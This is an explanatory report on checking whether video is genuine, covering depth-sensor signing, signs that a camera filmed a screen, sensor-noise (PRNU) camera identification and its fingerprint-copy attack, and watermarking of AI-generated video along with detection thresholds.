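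It is less clear how much the depth data proves. In its 2025 announcement, Sony promised "highly accurate verification" that a video shows real subjects, but gave no error rate. Elsewhere, Sony says only that depth "provides more information for the verification process". Newsrooms also need a subscription to Sony's validation site to run the depth check. Without one, they can still read the C2PA signature, and subscribers can publish a link to a report on the depth result. As of May 2026, eleven Sony models could sign video, but one of them, the PXW-Z300 camcorder, didn't support depth detection.

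A photo of a television would fit Apple's description of Reference Image, which Apple (2026) said at launch confirms "what the sensor saw at the moment of capture". Apple's design post sets a slightly stronger goal, an image that viewers can trust to match "the scene that was actually photographed", but that scene can also be a television. Apple's private neural network may not help, since a real sensor pointed at a screen produces real sensor data and, as Gregory noted, the post leaves open whether the network checks for screens.

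### Signs that a camera filmed a screen

The best-known sign of a filmed screen is moiré, a pattern of broad ripples or coloured bands. *Combined Flicker-banding and Moire Removal for Screen-Captured Images* (2026) explains that it arises when the display's pixel grid and the sensor's pixel grid don't line up. For example, if 1,000 columns of display pixels fall across 1,040 columns of sensor pixels, the two grids drift in and out of step 40 times across the picture and can produce 40 bands.

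Flicker has a similar cause, but it involves timing. Many displays control brightness by rapidly switching their light on and off, while most cameras read the sensor row by row. Different rows therefore record the display at different points in its cycle. If the light switches on and off 240 times a second and the camera takes a sixtieth of a second to read all its rows, four dark bands can appear in the frame.

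The lens's focus distance can also reveal that a camera filmed a screen. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (Sood, Natgunanathan and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the signs of recapture. If a picture appears to show a whole street but the lens was focused at two metres, an examiner has reason to ask why. The paper also lists uneven lighting, colour changes caused by the display's backlight, and doubled tone mapping, in which two devices have each adjusted the picture's brightness and contrast.

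Camera movement provides evidence that a single picture can't. When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift across the frame more than distant ones:

shift in pixels = focal length in pixels × sideways movement ÷ distance

When a camera with a focal length of 1,500 pixels moves 10 centimetres, a lamp post 2 metres away shifts by 75 pixels in the image and a house 50 metres away shifts by 3. In a still picture on a screen 2 metres away, both would shift by 75 pixels. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) uses this difference to separate a static panel from a scene with real depth. A reflection of the person holding the camera can reveal a sheet of clear glass in front of a real scene, which movement can't. Such a reflection is weak evidence of a screen, since the glass may be a window.

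### Measuring depth

The most direct test of a depth check on signing cameras is *Scoop* (Liu, Farrukh and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Irvine, and Microsoft. To see whether people could spot recaptured photos without help, the team first showed 43 students 16 photos, half of them original and half photographed from high-quality televisions. The students knew that some were recaptures, but they classified only 50.15% correctly, no better than guessing. People who aren't expecting a recapture would probably do worse.

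Scoop uses a time-of-flight sensor, which measures distance from the time light takes to travel to an object and back. Flatness alone is weak evidence of a screen because walls and floors are also flat. So Scoop makes two depth maps, one from the sensor and one from a neural network that estimates how deep the scene looks in the picture, and flags areas where they disagree. The distances below are invented.

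| What the camera faces | Depth the picture suggests | Depth the sensor measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flooded kitchen | 1 to 5 metres | 1 to 5 metres | Not flagged |
| The same kitchen on a television | 1 to 5 metres | 2 metres throughout | Flagged |
| A blank wall | Flat | Flat | Not flagged |

The researchers built a dataset of 78 recaptures and 44 ordinary scenes, including both photos and videos. Scoop was 94.81% accurate on an iPhone 14 Pro and 74.03% accurate on a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus, which has a different kind of depth sensor. These figures combine photos and videos, so they don't show whether videos are harder to classify than photos.

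A false positive is a genuine scene that Scoop flags as a recapture. The team reports a false positive rate of 17.78% on the Samsung and as low as 0.02% on the iPhone. The iPhone figure can't be a share of whole scenes, because a single mistake among 44 ordinary scenes would already be 2.3%.

Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 signed clips, 10 of them recaptures. If the Samsung's accuracy is also its detection rate, the check would flag about 7 recaptures and 176 genuine clips, so only one flagged clip in 26 would be a recapture. With the iPhone's accuracy and an assumed false positive rate of 2%, it would flag 9 or 10 recaptures and about 20 genuine clips. An editor could check 30 clips by hand, and Liu and colleagues intend Scoop for that kind of use. It highlights suspicious areas and leaves the viewer to decide whether anyone meant to deceive, since a recapture may be innocent, such as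 a photo of a televised football match.

Scoop doesn't help when the real subject is flat, so an insurer shouldn't treat a pass as evidence that a photographed contract is genuine. The phones' depth sensors reach only about 8 metres, which covers most rooms but not most of a flooded street. Some professional sensors reach hundreds of metres. The tests covered only flat displays.

### Results on photographs

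Most other recapture tests use still photographs. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) calls recapture a "potential major flaw" of marking pictures inside the camera, but argues that detecting it is a narrower and easier problem than detecting everything AI can make. Some results support this. Sood and colleagues' detector misclassified five of 450 images it had not seen in training, an accuracy of 98.89%. But they designed it to stop people from forwarding private pictures photographed from someone else's phone, so a newsroom can't assume the same accuracy on news photographs.

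A detector may also have learned quirks of its training pictures. *Receipt Replay OOD* (Vinogradov, 2026) trained three detectors on photos of identity documents and tested them on shop receipts. The test set contains 497 photos of real receipts and 804 of receipts displayed on screens, taken with three phones and two laptops. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Familiar kind of document | Receipts |
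|---|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Network already trained on general photos | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| DINOv2, a large general vision model, with a new final layer | 0.87 | 0.82 |

All three detectors did about equally well on the familiar documents, so a newsroom choosing between them on that test would not have known that one was useless on other material. The subject, the cameras and the screens all changed at once, so the experiment can't show which change reduced accuracy. The third detector kept most of its accuracy, perhaps because its underlying model had learned from a much wider range of pictures. Recapture detection may well be easier than general AI detection, but it too can fail on unfamiliar material.

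Commercial figures deserve the same caution. Sood and colleagues list the app VeraSnap as detecting screens with more than 96% accuracy and a 5% false positive rate. At that rate, it would wrongly flag one in 20 genuine pictures.

### Results on video

There is less published evidence on video, although video gives a detector more information. *Through the Lens* (2025) tested deepfake detectors on videos filmed from screens, which is a different task from recognising the screen. It also compared two monitors and found that the BenQ tended to produce stronger moiré than the LG, so a lack of visible moiré is poor evidence that no screen was present.

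*Moiré Video Authentication* (2026) uses moiré as evidence that a video is real. The researchers placed a grating in the scene, producing fringes that move predictably as the camera or grating moves. They recorded 87 videos of about 15 seconds each, with 12 people in 29 places, and compared them with computer-rendered and AI-generated videos. They didn't test videos filmed from a screen, so their results don't show whether the method would help against recapture.

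A phone's motion sensors could add evidence because they record how a hand moves the camera. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) tested this for selfies in identity checks. Motion data exposed some false recordings, but even the best method accepted 67.8% of those in one difficult group. There were few simulated attacks. The researchers also had no videos of the faces, so they couldn't test the more promising idea of checking whether movement in the picture matches movement of the phone.

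### Better displays against more sensors

Sood and colleagues warn that high-resolution 4K and OLED displays weaken traces such as moiré. This will probably continue because display makers want their screens to look as much like real scenes as possible. A detector that relies on fine pixel patterns may lose accuracy with each generation of screens, even if nobody is trying to defeat it.

Better generators make it easier to produce something worth showing on the screen, and they remove mistakes that a careful viewer might have noticed. But a television showing a realistic synthetic street is still flat. If anything, a more realistic street suggests more depth, which makes the mismatch that Scoop looks for clearer.

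This favours checks based on geometry and is the best argument for combining sensors. *RealSeal* (2024) argues for comparing depth, infrared, motion and the picture, since a forger would have to make all of them agree. If one check misses 5% of recaptures, another misses 20%, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of recaptures would get past both. In practice, the same scenes may be difficult for both checks, which would reduce the benefit.

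False alarms also affect honest photographers. If the two checks wrongly flag 2% and 5% of genuine scenes, and either can raise an alarm, the combined false positive rate is almost 7%. A newsroom can tolerate that if an alarm leads to a phone call, but a camera that didn't sign flagged footage would sometimes leave real evidence unsigned.

Recapture already takes a forger more effort than posting a generated clip, because someone has to set up a camera and a display for each recording. Liu and colleagues don't consider that effort prohibitive. Depth data would add to it, and if the camera signs that data with the video, examiners can apply better software to old footage later. The case for geometry is stronger than the case for moiré, but it rests on small tests, none of which tested a full set of combined sensors against someone trying to deceive all of them.

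### Scenes staged for the camera

A staged event has real depth, produces no moiré and shifts correctly as the camera moves. If a film crew flooded a street and hired people to wade through it, a signing camera would record the performance authentically, and the recording should pass every recapture check. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative' for iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) noted that Apple's system can't determine whether someone staged a scene or presented it misleadingly.

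More sensors could expose some props. *RealSeal* gives the example of a running engine, which has a different heat pattern from a lifeless replica. Heat can't show whether a person is acting, though, or whether the crew asked a real resident to walk through the water a second time. To find that out, a newsroom would have to ask people who were there or look for footage from before and after the signed clip.

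## Can sensor noise show that footage came from a real camera?

Sensor noise can show that a clip came from a camera the examiner already has, even if that camera never signed its footage. It usually can't show that a clip of unknown origin came from a real camera, which is what people most often want to know about suspected AI video. Matches with a known camera have also become less certain, because current phones process pictures so heavily that two phones can appear to have the same noise fingerprint.

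### Where the fingerprint comes from

PRNU comes from small, unavoidable manufacturing imperfections in the silicon and lasts for the life of the sensor. A textbook chapter by Kirchner explains that it works as a fingerprint because the pattern looks random and has so many values that two sensors are extremely unlikely to have the same pattern.

The standard model of a recorded picture is:

I = X + XK + N

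Here, I is the brightness the camera records at a pixel, X is the true brightness, K is the pixel's fingerprint value, and N is all other noise. If K is 0.01, the pixel adds 2 to a true brightness of 200. At a brightness of 10, it adds only 0.1, less than the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit picture, so dark pictures contain little of the fingerprint. Fully overexposed pixels contain none, because they record the maximum value.

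Exposure greatly affects the accuracy of sensor-noise matching. *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* (Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink, 2026) cites an experiment by Flenner and Farid in which about one in 200 comparisons with underexposed pictures gave a false match. With overexposed pictures, the test missed many true matches.

The scene is far stronger than the fingerprint, so the examiner has to remove it first. Software smooths the picture with a denoising filter F and subtracts the result from the original:

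W = I − F(I)

The remainder, W, is called the residual. It contains the fingerprint, random noise and some leftover scene detail. The examiner then combines the residuals of many pictures from the same camera, pixel by pixel:

K = Σ(W × I) ÷ Σ(I²)

This is a weighted average that gives bright pictures more influence. Averaging largely cancels out random noise. If the noise typically changes a pixel by 5 in one picture, averaging 25 similar pictures reduces that to about 1. Evenly lit subjects such as a clear sky work best because they leave little scene detail in the residual.

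### A match and a non-match

Suppose an examiner has a camera's fingerprint and wants to know whether the camera recorded either of two frames. This example uses invented values for six pixels, each with a brightness of 100.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from the fingerprint | +2 | −1 | +1 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Residual of frame A | +3 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
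| Residual of frame B | +1 | +2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The examiner multiplies each residual by the expected value and adds the results, which gives 12 for frame A and 2 for frame B. A noisy frame could produce a large total by chance, so the examiner also calculates totals for the same frame with the fingerprint in the wrong place. Shifting the fingerprint one pixel at a time gives −3, −1, −4, −7 and 3 for frame A, and 7, −5, −6, −5 and 7 for frame B.

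The peak-to-correlation energy (PCE) is the square of the aligned total divided by the average of the squared misaligned totals. It is 144 ÷ 16.8, or 8.6, for frame A and 4 ÷ 36.8, or 0.1, for frame B, so frame A fits the camera much better.

Real pictures have millions of pixels, which makes the test far more sensitive. If the noise is random, the score is roughly:

PCE ≈ number of pixels × correlation²

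Correlation measures how closely two patterns agree, with 0 meaning no relation and 1 a perfect match. A correlation of 0.01 is far too weak to see, but it gives a 12-megapixel photo a score of about 1,200, a full-HD video frame about 207, and an 854×480 frame only 41.

Examiners usually call a score above 60 a match. They often have to try every possible alignment, for instance when someone has cropped the picture, and keep the highest score. With 12 million alignments, chance alone would produce a best score of about 29, so the threshold has to be well above that.

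### The test on a million photos

Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan developed the method. In *Determining digital image origin using sensor imperfections* (2005), they correctly identified which of nine cameras had taken each of several thousand pictures, even though two of the cameras were the same model. In *Digital camera identification from sensor pattern noise* (2006), they used about 320 pictures from nine cameras to estimate error rates and see how JPEG compression and other common processing changed them.

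Nine cameras are too few to show how often a photo matches the wrong camera by chance, so Goljan, Fridrich and Filler ran a larger test using photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr. *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (2009) covers more than a million photos from 6,896 cameras of 150 models. At a threshold of 60, the test found 97.6% of true matches. The false positive rate, the share of comparisons that matched a photo to a camera that didn't take it, was one in 100,000.

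That rate is reassuring when the police test one suspect's camera, but if they searched a database of a million camera fingerprints, they could expect about ten false matches.

### Phones that seem to share a fingerprint

The Flickr photos were taken before phones routinely merged several exposures and redrew fine detail. This processing can leave its own pattern, which may be the same on all phones that run the same software. In the test, a match on the software's pattern can then look like a match on the sensor's.

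*Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río, 2025) reports such a pattern in the international versions of Samsung's Galaxy S9 and S10 phones. In the cheaper A53 to A56 models, most comparisons scored above 10,000 whether or not the examiner had the right phone. Samsung's newer S models seem to have lost the pattern, but the 2025 A56 still has it. iPhones have a similar problem in portrait mode, where Apple's software embeds a synthetic noise pattern (*Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern*, 2025).

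Raw pictures can solve the problem because they bypass most of the processing. The fingerprint that the Samsung team estimated from an S10's raw pictures matched 94% of the phone's ordinary photos at the usual threshold, with no false matches. But the examiner needs the phone itself to take the raw pictures, and A series phones can't save them.

Most of the S10 photos that the test missed had been merged from several exposures. The phone moves parts of the picture to line the exposures up. In one example, a block had moved five pixels in one direction and three in the other, which is enough to misalign the fingerprint there.

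*A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* (Loison, Bammey and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on current phones. The team collected 1,200 photos from 30 phones and compared each phone only with others of the same model and software version. They set the matching threshold separately for each group so that 5% of wrong phones matched.

| Phone | Number of phones | PCE needed | True matches found by PCE | True matches found by corrected score |
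|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 10 Pro XL | 4 | 2,051 | 53% | 78% |
| Pixel 10 Pro | 6 | 2,652 | 51% | 60% |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra, three software versions | 10 | 719 to 1,802 | 30% to 52% | 44% to 70% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, three software versions | 10 | 213 to 1,527 | 11% to 33% | 78% to 94% |

A threshold of 60 would have been useless here. The corrected score is the PCE for the suspected phone minus the photo's average PCE for the other phones in the group. If a photo scores 1,600 with the suspect's iPhone and an average of 1,500 with three others, most of the 1,600 comes from the shared pattern, and the corrected score is 100. The large improvement for iPhones suggests that the sensor's own fingerprint survives but the shared pattern hides it.

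The correction isn't ready for court. No group had more than six phones, and a 5% false positive rate is too high for forensic work. The experiment always included the phone that took the photo. When the experiment tested a wrong phone, the right phone raised the average of the others, which lowered the wrong phone's score. In a real case, the police may never have seen the right phone.

Learned noise reduction, in which a neural network cleans the picture, could also damage the fingerprint, which is itself a kind of noise. Loison and colleagues measured each phone's processing as a whole, so their figures don't isolate the effect of noise reduction. Even a small AI edit can remove a real photo's fingerprint. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), replacing part of a photo with generated content destroyed the fingerprint across the whole photo, because the model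 had re-encoded every pixel.

### Why video is harder

A video frame usually has fewer pixels than a photo, and the phone may use only part of the sensor or combine neighbouring pixels. The examiner has to work out the scaling and cropping before comparing the noise. In *Factors that Influence PRNU-Based Camera-Identification via Videos*, de Roos and Geradts (2021) tested a single iPhone 6 and found that higher resolution made the comparison more reliable, as the formula for PCE would suggest.

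*PRNU Estimation from Encoded Videos Using Block-Based Weighting* (2020) explains that compression weakens the fingerprint much more in a typical video frame than in a typical photo. The encoder removes fine detail and stores most frames only as changes from their neighbours. Electronic stabilisation also shifts and warps each frame to cancel hand movement, so the fingerprint lands in a different place in each one.

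Ferrara, Iuliani and Piva (2022), in *PRNU-Based Video Source Attribution*, measured how many individual frames matched the right camera on 34 phones and tablets, using a threshold of 50. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Phone | Stabilised | Complete frames that matched | Other frames that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4 | No | 85% | 51% |
| iPhone 4s, first phone | Yes | 51% | 13% |
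| iPhone 4s, second phone | Yes | 5% | 0.1% |
| Galaxy S3 | No | 19% | 2% |
| Galaxy S5 | No | 3% | 0.1% |
| Huawei P9 Lite | No | 0% | 0% |

Two phones of the same model gave very different results, and some phones without stabilisation did worse than phones with it. Ferrara and colleagues suggest this may be because the older phones in the collection compressed their videos more heavily, or because some reference fingerprints were poor.

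A single matching frame may be enough to identify a camera, so longer clips help. If 3.3% of complete frames match and the video has one complete frame a second, a ten-second clip has a 28% chance of containing at least one match, and a one-minute clip has an 87% chance. This assumes that frames match independently, which is optimistic for frames of the same scene. Searching more frames and alignments also makes a false match more likely.

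Even specialised methods perform poorly on strongly stabilised video. Altinisik and Sencar (2019), in *Source Camera Verification from Strongly Stabilized Videos*, searched for the changes that the stabilisation software had made to each frame. Ferrara and colleagues report that this method verified the source of only 23–30% of such videos. The first frame is often the most useful, since some phones leave it unstabilised.

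Platforms then compress the video again. The survey *Algorithms and Methods for Individual Source Camera Identification* describes an experiment with videos from ten phones sent through WhatsApp. Most of the cameras could still be identified, but not from videos sent with the iPhone version of the app. *Identification of Social-Media Platform of Videos through the Use of Shared Features* reports that earlier work on YouTube videos was also limited, because the platform can change the compression, resolution and shape of the picture.

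All these phones are old, and the videos lack the newest processing. Nobody appears to have repeated Loison and colleagues' comparison using video from current phones.

### What a missing match means

An examiner can use PRNU only to test whether a file matches a known sensor, and needs a camera to compare it with. If the flooded street clip doesn't match a resident's phone, the resident may have used another phone, the stabilisation may have hidden the fingerprint, or a model may have generated the clip.

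A check could look for sensor noise in general instead of one sensor's fingerprint. Apple's private check of raw data, described earlier, works roughly this way, but it uses data that hasn't been compressed. *Boon or Bane* (Klier and Baier, 2026) examined finished pictures and found that noise varied with brightness similarly in generated images and phone photos, with more noise in darker areas. Models have apparently learned this pattern from real photos.

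Generators also leave repeating patterns. Klier and Baier estimated fingerprints for ChatGPT 5 and Adobe's Firefly Image 4 from just three images at each size. Compared with these fingerprints, other images of the same size from the same generator had median scores of about 549,000 for ChatGPT and 61,000 for Firefly. At a different size, the medians fell to between 30 and 35, no higher than for unrelated pictures. An examiner therefore shouldn't conclude that a clip came from a camera just because its frames share a noise pattern.

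The same study found a more dangerous error, which could lead an examiner following the standard procedure to attribute a generated image to an innocent person's phone. Klier and Baier compared generated images with the fingerprints of 22 real phones, and every ChatGPT image scored above 60 with every phone. The false positive rate for Firefly images was 61%.

The false matches came from an anomaly in the corner of the generated images and disappeared when the researchers kept only the central 512×512 pixels. The generators' own fingerprints remained easy to recognise. But a crop that small also removes most of the evidence from a real phone. A correlation of 0.01 scores 1,200 across a 12-megapixel photo but would score only 26 across the crop. Cutting off just the corners might keep more of the evidence, but someone would have to test that.

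Klier and Baier used still images, only 150 of them generated, and phones from 2021 or earlier. No comparable false match rate appears to exist for generated video. *Video as Natural Augmentation* (2026) found that the noise in generated video differs noticeably from the noise in generated images and also varies between models. It also found that video processing makes the noise in real and generated footage more alike. A detector might use such traces to recognise a familiar generator, but they don't establish that other footage came from a camera.

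### Copying a camera's fingerprint

Goljan, Fridrich and Chen, in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, showed that a picture can carry a sensor's fingerprint even if that sensor didn't take it, contrary to what the method assumes. Someone with enough of a person's published photos can estimate the camera's fingerprint from them and make an unrelated picture match that camera, with no visible change. The picture could be used to frame the camera's owner.

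They also proposed a defence, the triangle test, which compares three things: the disputed picture, one of the owner's own photos, and a fresh fingerprint from the owner's camera. If the camera really took both pictures, the fingerprint should be all that their noise has in common. An examiner can then predict how similar they should be. For two evenly lit pictures and an accurate fingerprint, the rule is roughly:

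expected correlation between the pictures = correlation of one with the fingerprint × correlation of the other with the fingerprint

If a suspected forgery and a photo from the camera correlate with the camera's fingerprint at 0.15 and 0.10, they should correlate with each other at about 0.015. If the examiner measures 0.03 instead, the extra similarity suggests that the forger used that photo to copy the fingerprint, because a copied fingerprint retains some of the random noise from each photo used to make it.

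Goljan and colleagues tested this on six forged pictures, using a test that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 photos the forger hadn't used. It identified all the stolen photos when the forger had used 20, 60–100% of them when the forger had used 50, and 20–76% when the forger had used 100, depending on the picture. The rate fell because each stolen photo contributes less when there are more of them.

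Those lower rates can still help the owner. Suppose the owner tests 1,000 photos, of which the forger used 100, and the test identifies 48% of the stolen ones. It would flag 48 stolen photos and about one that the forger hadn't used, a result that would be very unlikely by chance. If the forger used more than about 200 photos, the test becomes unreliable for single photos, but the owner can combine the results for many. If the forger planted the same fingerprint in two pictures, an examiner can also compare those pictures with each other, without having any of the stolen photos.

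Geradts (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, repeated the contest with simulated sensors. All 100 forgeries reached the usual threshold of 60. The triangle test detected all of them when set to wrongly flag 5% of genuine pictures as forgeries, and 99% of them when set to wrongly flag 1%. A conventional statistical cut-off wrongly flagged 13% of genuine pictures, so Geradts argues that examiners should set the cut-off using pictures of known origin.

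The simulation favoured the defence because the forger had only ten photos to work with, whereas someone with a public photo account may have posted hundreds. Simulated sensors also lack the shared patterns of current phones, and Geradts warns against using these thresholds in real cases.

### Generators that imitate camera noise

Camera traces forged by a neural network may be harder to expose than a simple copy. In *SpoC*, Cozzolino, Thies and colleagues (2021) trained a network to add camera traces to generated images. The resulting images fooled both programs that identify camera models and detectors of generated images, including some that the network had not encountered in training. However, the traces imitated a camera model, not an individual camera.

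Imitating a particular sensor takes more than realistic noise. The study of AI-edited photos also tested artificial noise that matched the general statistics of a real sensor, but it didn't reproduce the original camera's fingerprint. A generator can't produce that fingerprint unless it has learned it from that camera's pictures.

Geradts notes that researchers have since also transferred fingerprints onto AI-generated images. Such methods weaken the leftover similarity that the triangle test depends on, and Geradts considers it an open problem to detect them in a way that a court can follow. Once someone has copied a fingerprint, the camera's owner cannot revoke it, because the sensor will leave the same pattern in every picture it takes.

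### What it can still do in court

Police forces and other agencies already use PRNU as evidence, as Bhat and Bianchi (2022) note in *Investigating Inconsistencies in PRNU-Based Camera Identification*. Courts need to know how much a match should change their view. Forensic standards bodies recommend expressing this as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is if the suspect's camera took the picture and if another camera did. For a simple match it is:

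true match rate ÷ false positive rate

The Flickr test gives 0.976 ÷ 0.00001, or about 98,000. For iPhones running iOS 26.1, Loison and colleagues' results give 2.2 with the standard score and 19 with the corrected score.

Suppose ten phones are equally likely to have taken a photo, and the test matches one of them. A ratio of 98,000 raises the probability that the matched phone took the photo from 10% to more than 99.9%. A ratio of 19 raises it to 68%, and a ratio of 2.2 to only 20%. This comparison exaggerates the decline, because the Flickr test mostly compared different models and the recent study compared phones of the same model. A stricter threshold might also give a higher ratio, but 30 phones are too few to measure that ratio. Still, an expert who quoted the old error rate for a new iPhone would badly mislead a jury.

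Geradts and colleagues conclude that PRNU remains valuable but is no longer a universal "gold standard". PRNU evidence is strongest when the police have the camera, the original file and other devices of the same model for comparison. Examiners should run the test before anyone enhances the picture, since noise reduction can remove the fingerprint.

Sensor noise can also help find alterations. Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan, in *Detecting Digital Image Forgeries Using Sensor Pattern Noise*, looked for the fingerprint separately in different parts of a picture. If a genuine photo of a street matches the camera everywhere except around one car, someone may have added the car. A single score for the whole picture could miss this because the rest of the photo still matches.

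Networks that learn other device traces may eventually work better on video. According to Geradts and colleagues, some of these traces survive compression better and don't depend on the exact position of each pixel, so stabilisation matters less. But it is harder to explain to a court why such a network found a match.

The resources needed to match sensor noise also limit its use. *Media source similarity hashing* (Klier and Baier, 2025) describes investigators who instead search files' metadata for a suspect's camera model, although this is slow and anyone can remove the metadata.

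### What it can do for a newsroom

A newsroom rarely has the camera, but an editor can ask a resident who sends footage of a flood for the original file and some photos of a plain sky from the same phone. A specialist could then check whether the same sensor recorded both. A match would make it less likely that the resident had downloaded someone else's clip.

A match still wouldn't rule out a filmed screen. The editor shouldn't treat a mismatch as a sign of AI, especially if the phone stabilised the video.

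Banks are in a better position because they could record the sensor-noise fingerprint of a customer's phone in advance. *Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* (2025) proposes this kind of check for selfies. It acknowledges that compression and low resolution weaken the method and that generators may be designed to imitate sensor noise.

The same technique can endanger a newsroom's sources. Researchers have used PRNU to link social media profiles whose pictures came from the same sensor. Someone who films a protest anonymously could be identified from holiday photos posted under their own name, even if they removed the video's metadata.

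## Can generators be made to mark their own video?

Developers add watermarks to generated video deliberately, unlike the noise that cameras leave in footage by accident. Watermarking takes little enough computation to work even on video made in real time, and several large companies now use the same system, Google's SynthID. But many generators may not watermark their output, and researchers have shown that a second generative model can erase some watermarks.

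### Hiding a message in the pixels

The best-documented system for video is Meta's Video Seal, because Meta released the code and the trained models. Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues (2024), in *Video Seal*, explain how it hides a message of 96 bits, each a 0 or a 1. A neural network called the embedder takes the message and a copy of the frame shrunk to 256×256 pixels, and produces a faint pattern. The software enlarges the pattern to the frame's full size and adds it to the picture:

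marked frame = original frame + strength × pattern

A stronger mark is easier to detect but also easier to see. To save time, the embedder works on only one frame in four, and the software copies its pattern to the next three. Longer gaps would save more time, but the pattern could then show up as a shadow when something moves quickly.

A second network, the extractor, reads the message. It gives every bit a score in every frame, and the software averages each bit's scores over the video. If three frames score a bit +2, −1 and +2, the average is +1, so the software reads a 1 even though one frame pointed to a 0. Longer clips are therefore easier to read. Meta trained the two networks together and cropped, brightened or compressed the marked frames before the extractor read them, so the embedder learned to make patterns that the extractor could still read after these changes.

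SynthID has a similar design. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for images, which Google also uses on video frames. It treats detecting a mark and reading its message as separate tasks. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any generator, including future ones, without a new detector for each.

Other methods add the mark while the model generates the video. Diffusion models, the most common kind of video generator, start with random noise and gradually turn it into pictures. *SIGMark* (2026) reviews several methods that hide the message in that starting noise. One of them, VideoShield, stores it in the pattern of positive and negative noise values, and its detector has to run the generation process backwards to estimate the original noise. *Video Signature* (2025) instead retrains the model's decoder, which produces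 the final pixels, so that all its output carries the mark. *SPDMark* (2025) adjusts selected parameters of the model and can give each frame its own mark.

If a detector reads frames separately, it also needs a rule for judging the whole video. Suppose someone inserts one second of synthetic footage into a ten-second clip of a real flood. Only 30 of the 300 frames carry a mark, so a majority vote would miss it. A rule that needs only 20 marked frames would catch it, but a forger could then get a real video flagged as synthetic by putting false marks on just 20 frames. In the *VideoMarkBench* tests, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that the rule that needed only a few marked frames was the hardest to defeat by removing marks and the easiest to defeat by forging them.

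### Milliseconds per frame

Jiang and colleagues timed four methods on their collection of 1,350 generated videos, which average 50 frames each.

| Watermark | Where it puts the mark | Time to add, per video | Time to detect, per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | Every finished frame | 15 ms | 1.5 ms |
| REVMark | Groups of eight finished frames | 27 ms | 21 ms |
| Video Seal | Selected finished frames, copied to their neighbours | 158 ms | 46 ms |
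| VideoShield | The starting noise | 1.6 ms | 10.9 s |

If the averages cover the whole collection, Video Seal takes about 3 milliseconds per frame. Fernandez and colleagues reported that it took longer on an older graphics processor, at 0.42 seconds per second of video, or about 17 milliseconds per frame at 24 frames a second. They attributed much of that time to moving large frames between the main processor and the graphics processor. A generator's frames are already on a graphics processor, which should avoid some of the delay.

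The fastest generator described earlier, from Chou and colleagues, makes four frames in 36 milliseconds. Adding Video Seal at 3 milliseconds per frame would bring that to about 48 milliseconds, still within the team's limit of 50. This estimate is rough because the two measurements come from different hardware. Google aims to keep SynthID's added time below 10% of generation time, and Gowal and colleagues note that marking can largely run alongside generation when the output is video. A mark built into the model adds almost no time.

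Speed therefore doesn't explain why a real-time generator would lack a mark. As of late 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the commercial systems from Runway and Decart add one.

Detection time matters more at scale because a platform may want to check every upload. At the speeds in the table, checking a billion videos would take about 17 months of processor time for Video Seal and 345 years for VideoShield. Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to run far more often than encoders, which is one reason Google chose to mark finished frames.

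### Matching 64 bits by chance

An extractor produces a message from any video, marked or not, so the detector needs a threshold for how many bits must match before it reports a mark. A false positive is an unmarked video that the detector reports as marked.

Suppose a generator puts the same 64-bit message in all its videos, and each bit read from an unmarked video has an even chance of matching. The probability that at least *k* bits match is:

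P = [C(64, *k*) + C(64, *k* + 1) + … + C(64, 64)] ÷ 2⁶⁴

C(64, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 64 bits match. An unmarked video matches 32 bits on average.

| Matching bits required | Chance for one unmarked video | False positives in a billion unmarked uploads |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3% | 30 million |
| 48 | 1 in 26,000 | 39,000 |
| 52 | 1 in 4.4 million | 230 |
| 54 | 1 in 100 million | 10 |
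| 56 | 1 in 3.6 billion | 0.3 |

A platform could tolerate ten false positives in a billion. But at that threshold, a marked video goes undetected if editing or compression has changed more than ten of the 64 bits in its mark.

Using many messages makes false positives more common. If a company gave each of a million users a separate message and compared every upload with all of them, about 1% of unmarked videos would wrongly match at a threshold of 54, or 10 million in a billion.

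The calculation also assumes that the bits behave like fair coins, and Gowal and colleagues point out that they usually don't. For example, a network may tend to read certain bits as 1 in any picture with a plain sky. Google instead sets its threshold using real examples of unmarked content. That is sounder, but to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 1 in 100 million, a company would have to check about 300 million unmarked videos and find no false positives.

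Published tests use much looser thresholds. Gowal and colleagues report results at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would mean a million false positives in a billion unmarked uploads. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, writes that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated a file. That claim is reasonable only if Google's public detector is far stricter than the one tested.

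### Compression, cropping and filmed screens

In Google's own tests on 10,000 still pictures, the version of SynthID it offers to partners was far more robust than its rivals. The table shows the share of marked pictures each detector recognised at the 0.1% false positive rate.

| Watermark | Everyday changes of random strength | The same changes at their most severe | Severe cropping, rotation and similar changes | Severe combinations of changes |
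|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID, partner version | 99.98% | 99.72% | 99.97% | 98.1% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 88.8% | 76.8% | 51.7% | 31.2% |
| StegaStamp | 72.5% | 66.7% | 15.6% | 27.5% |

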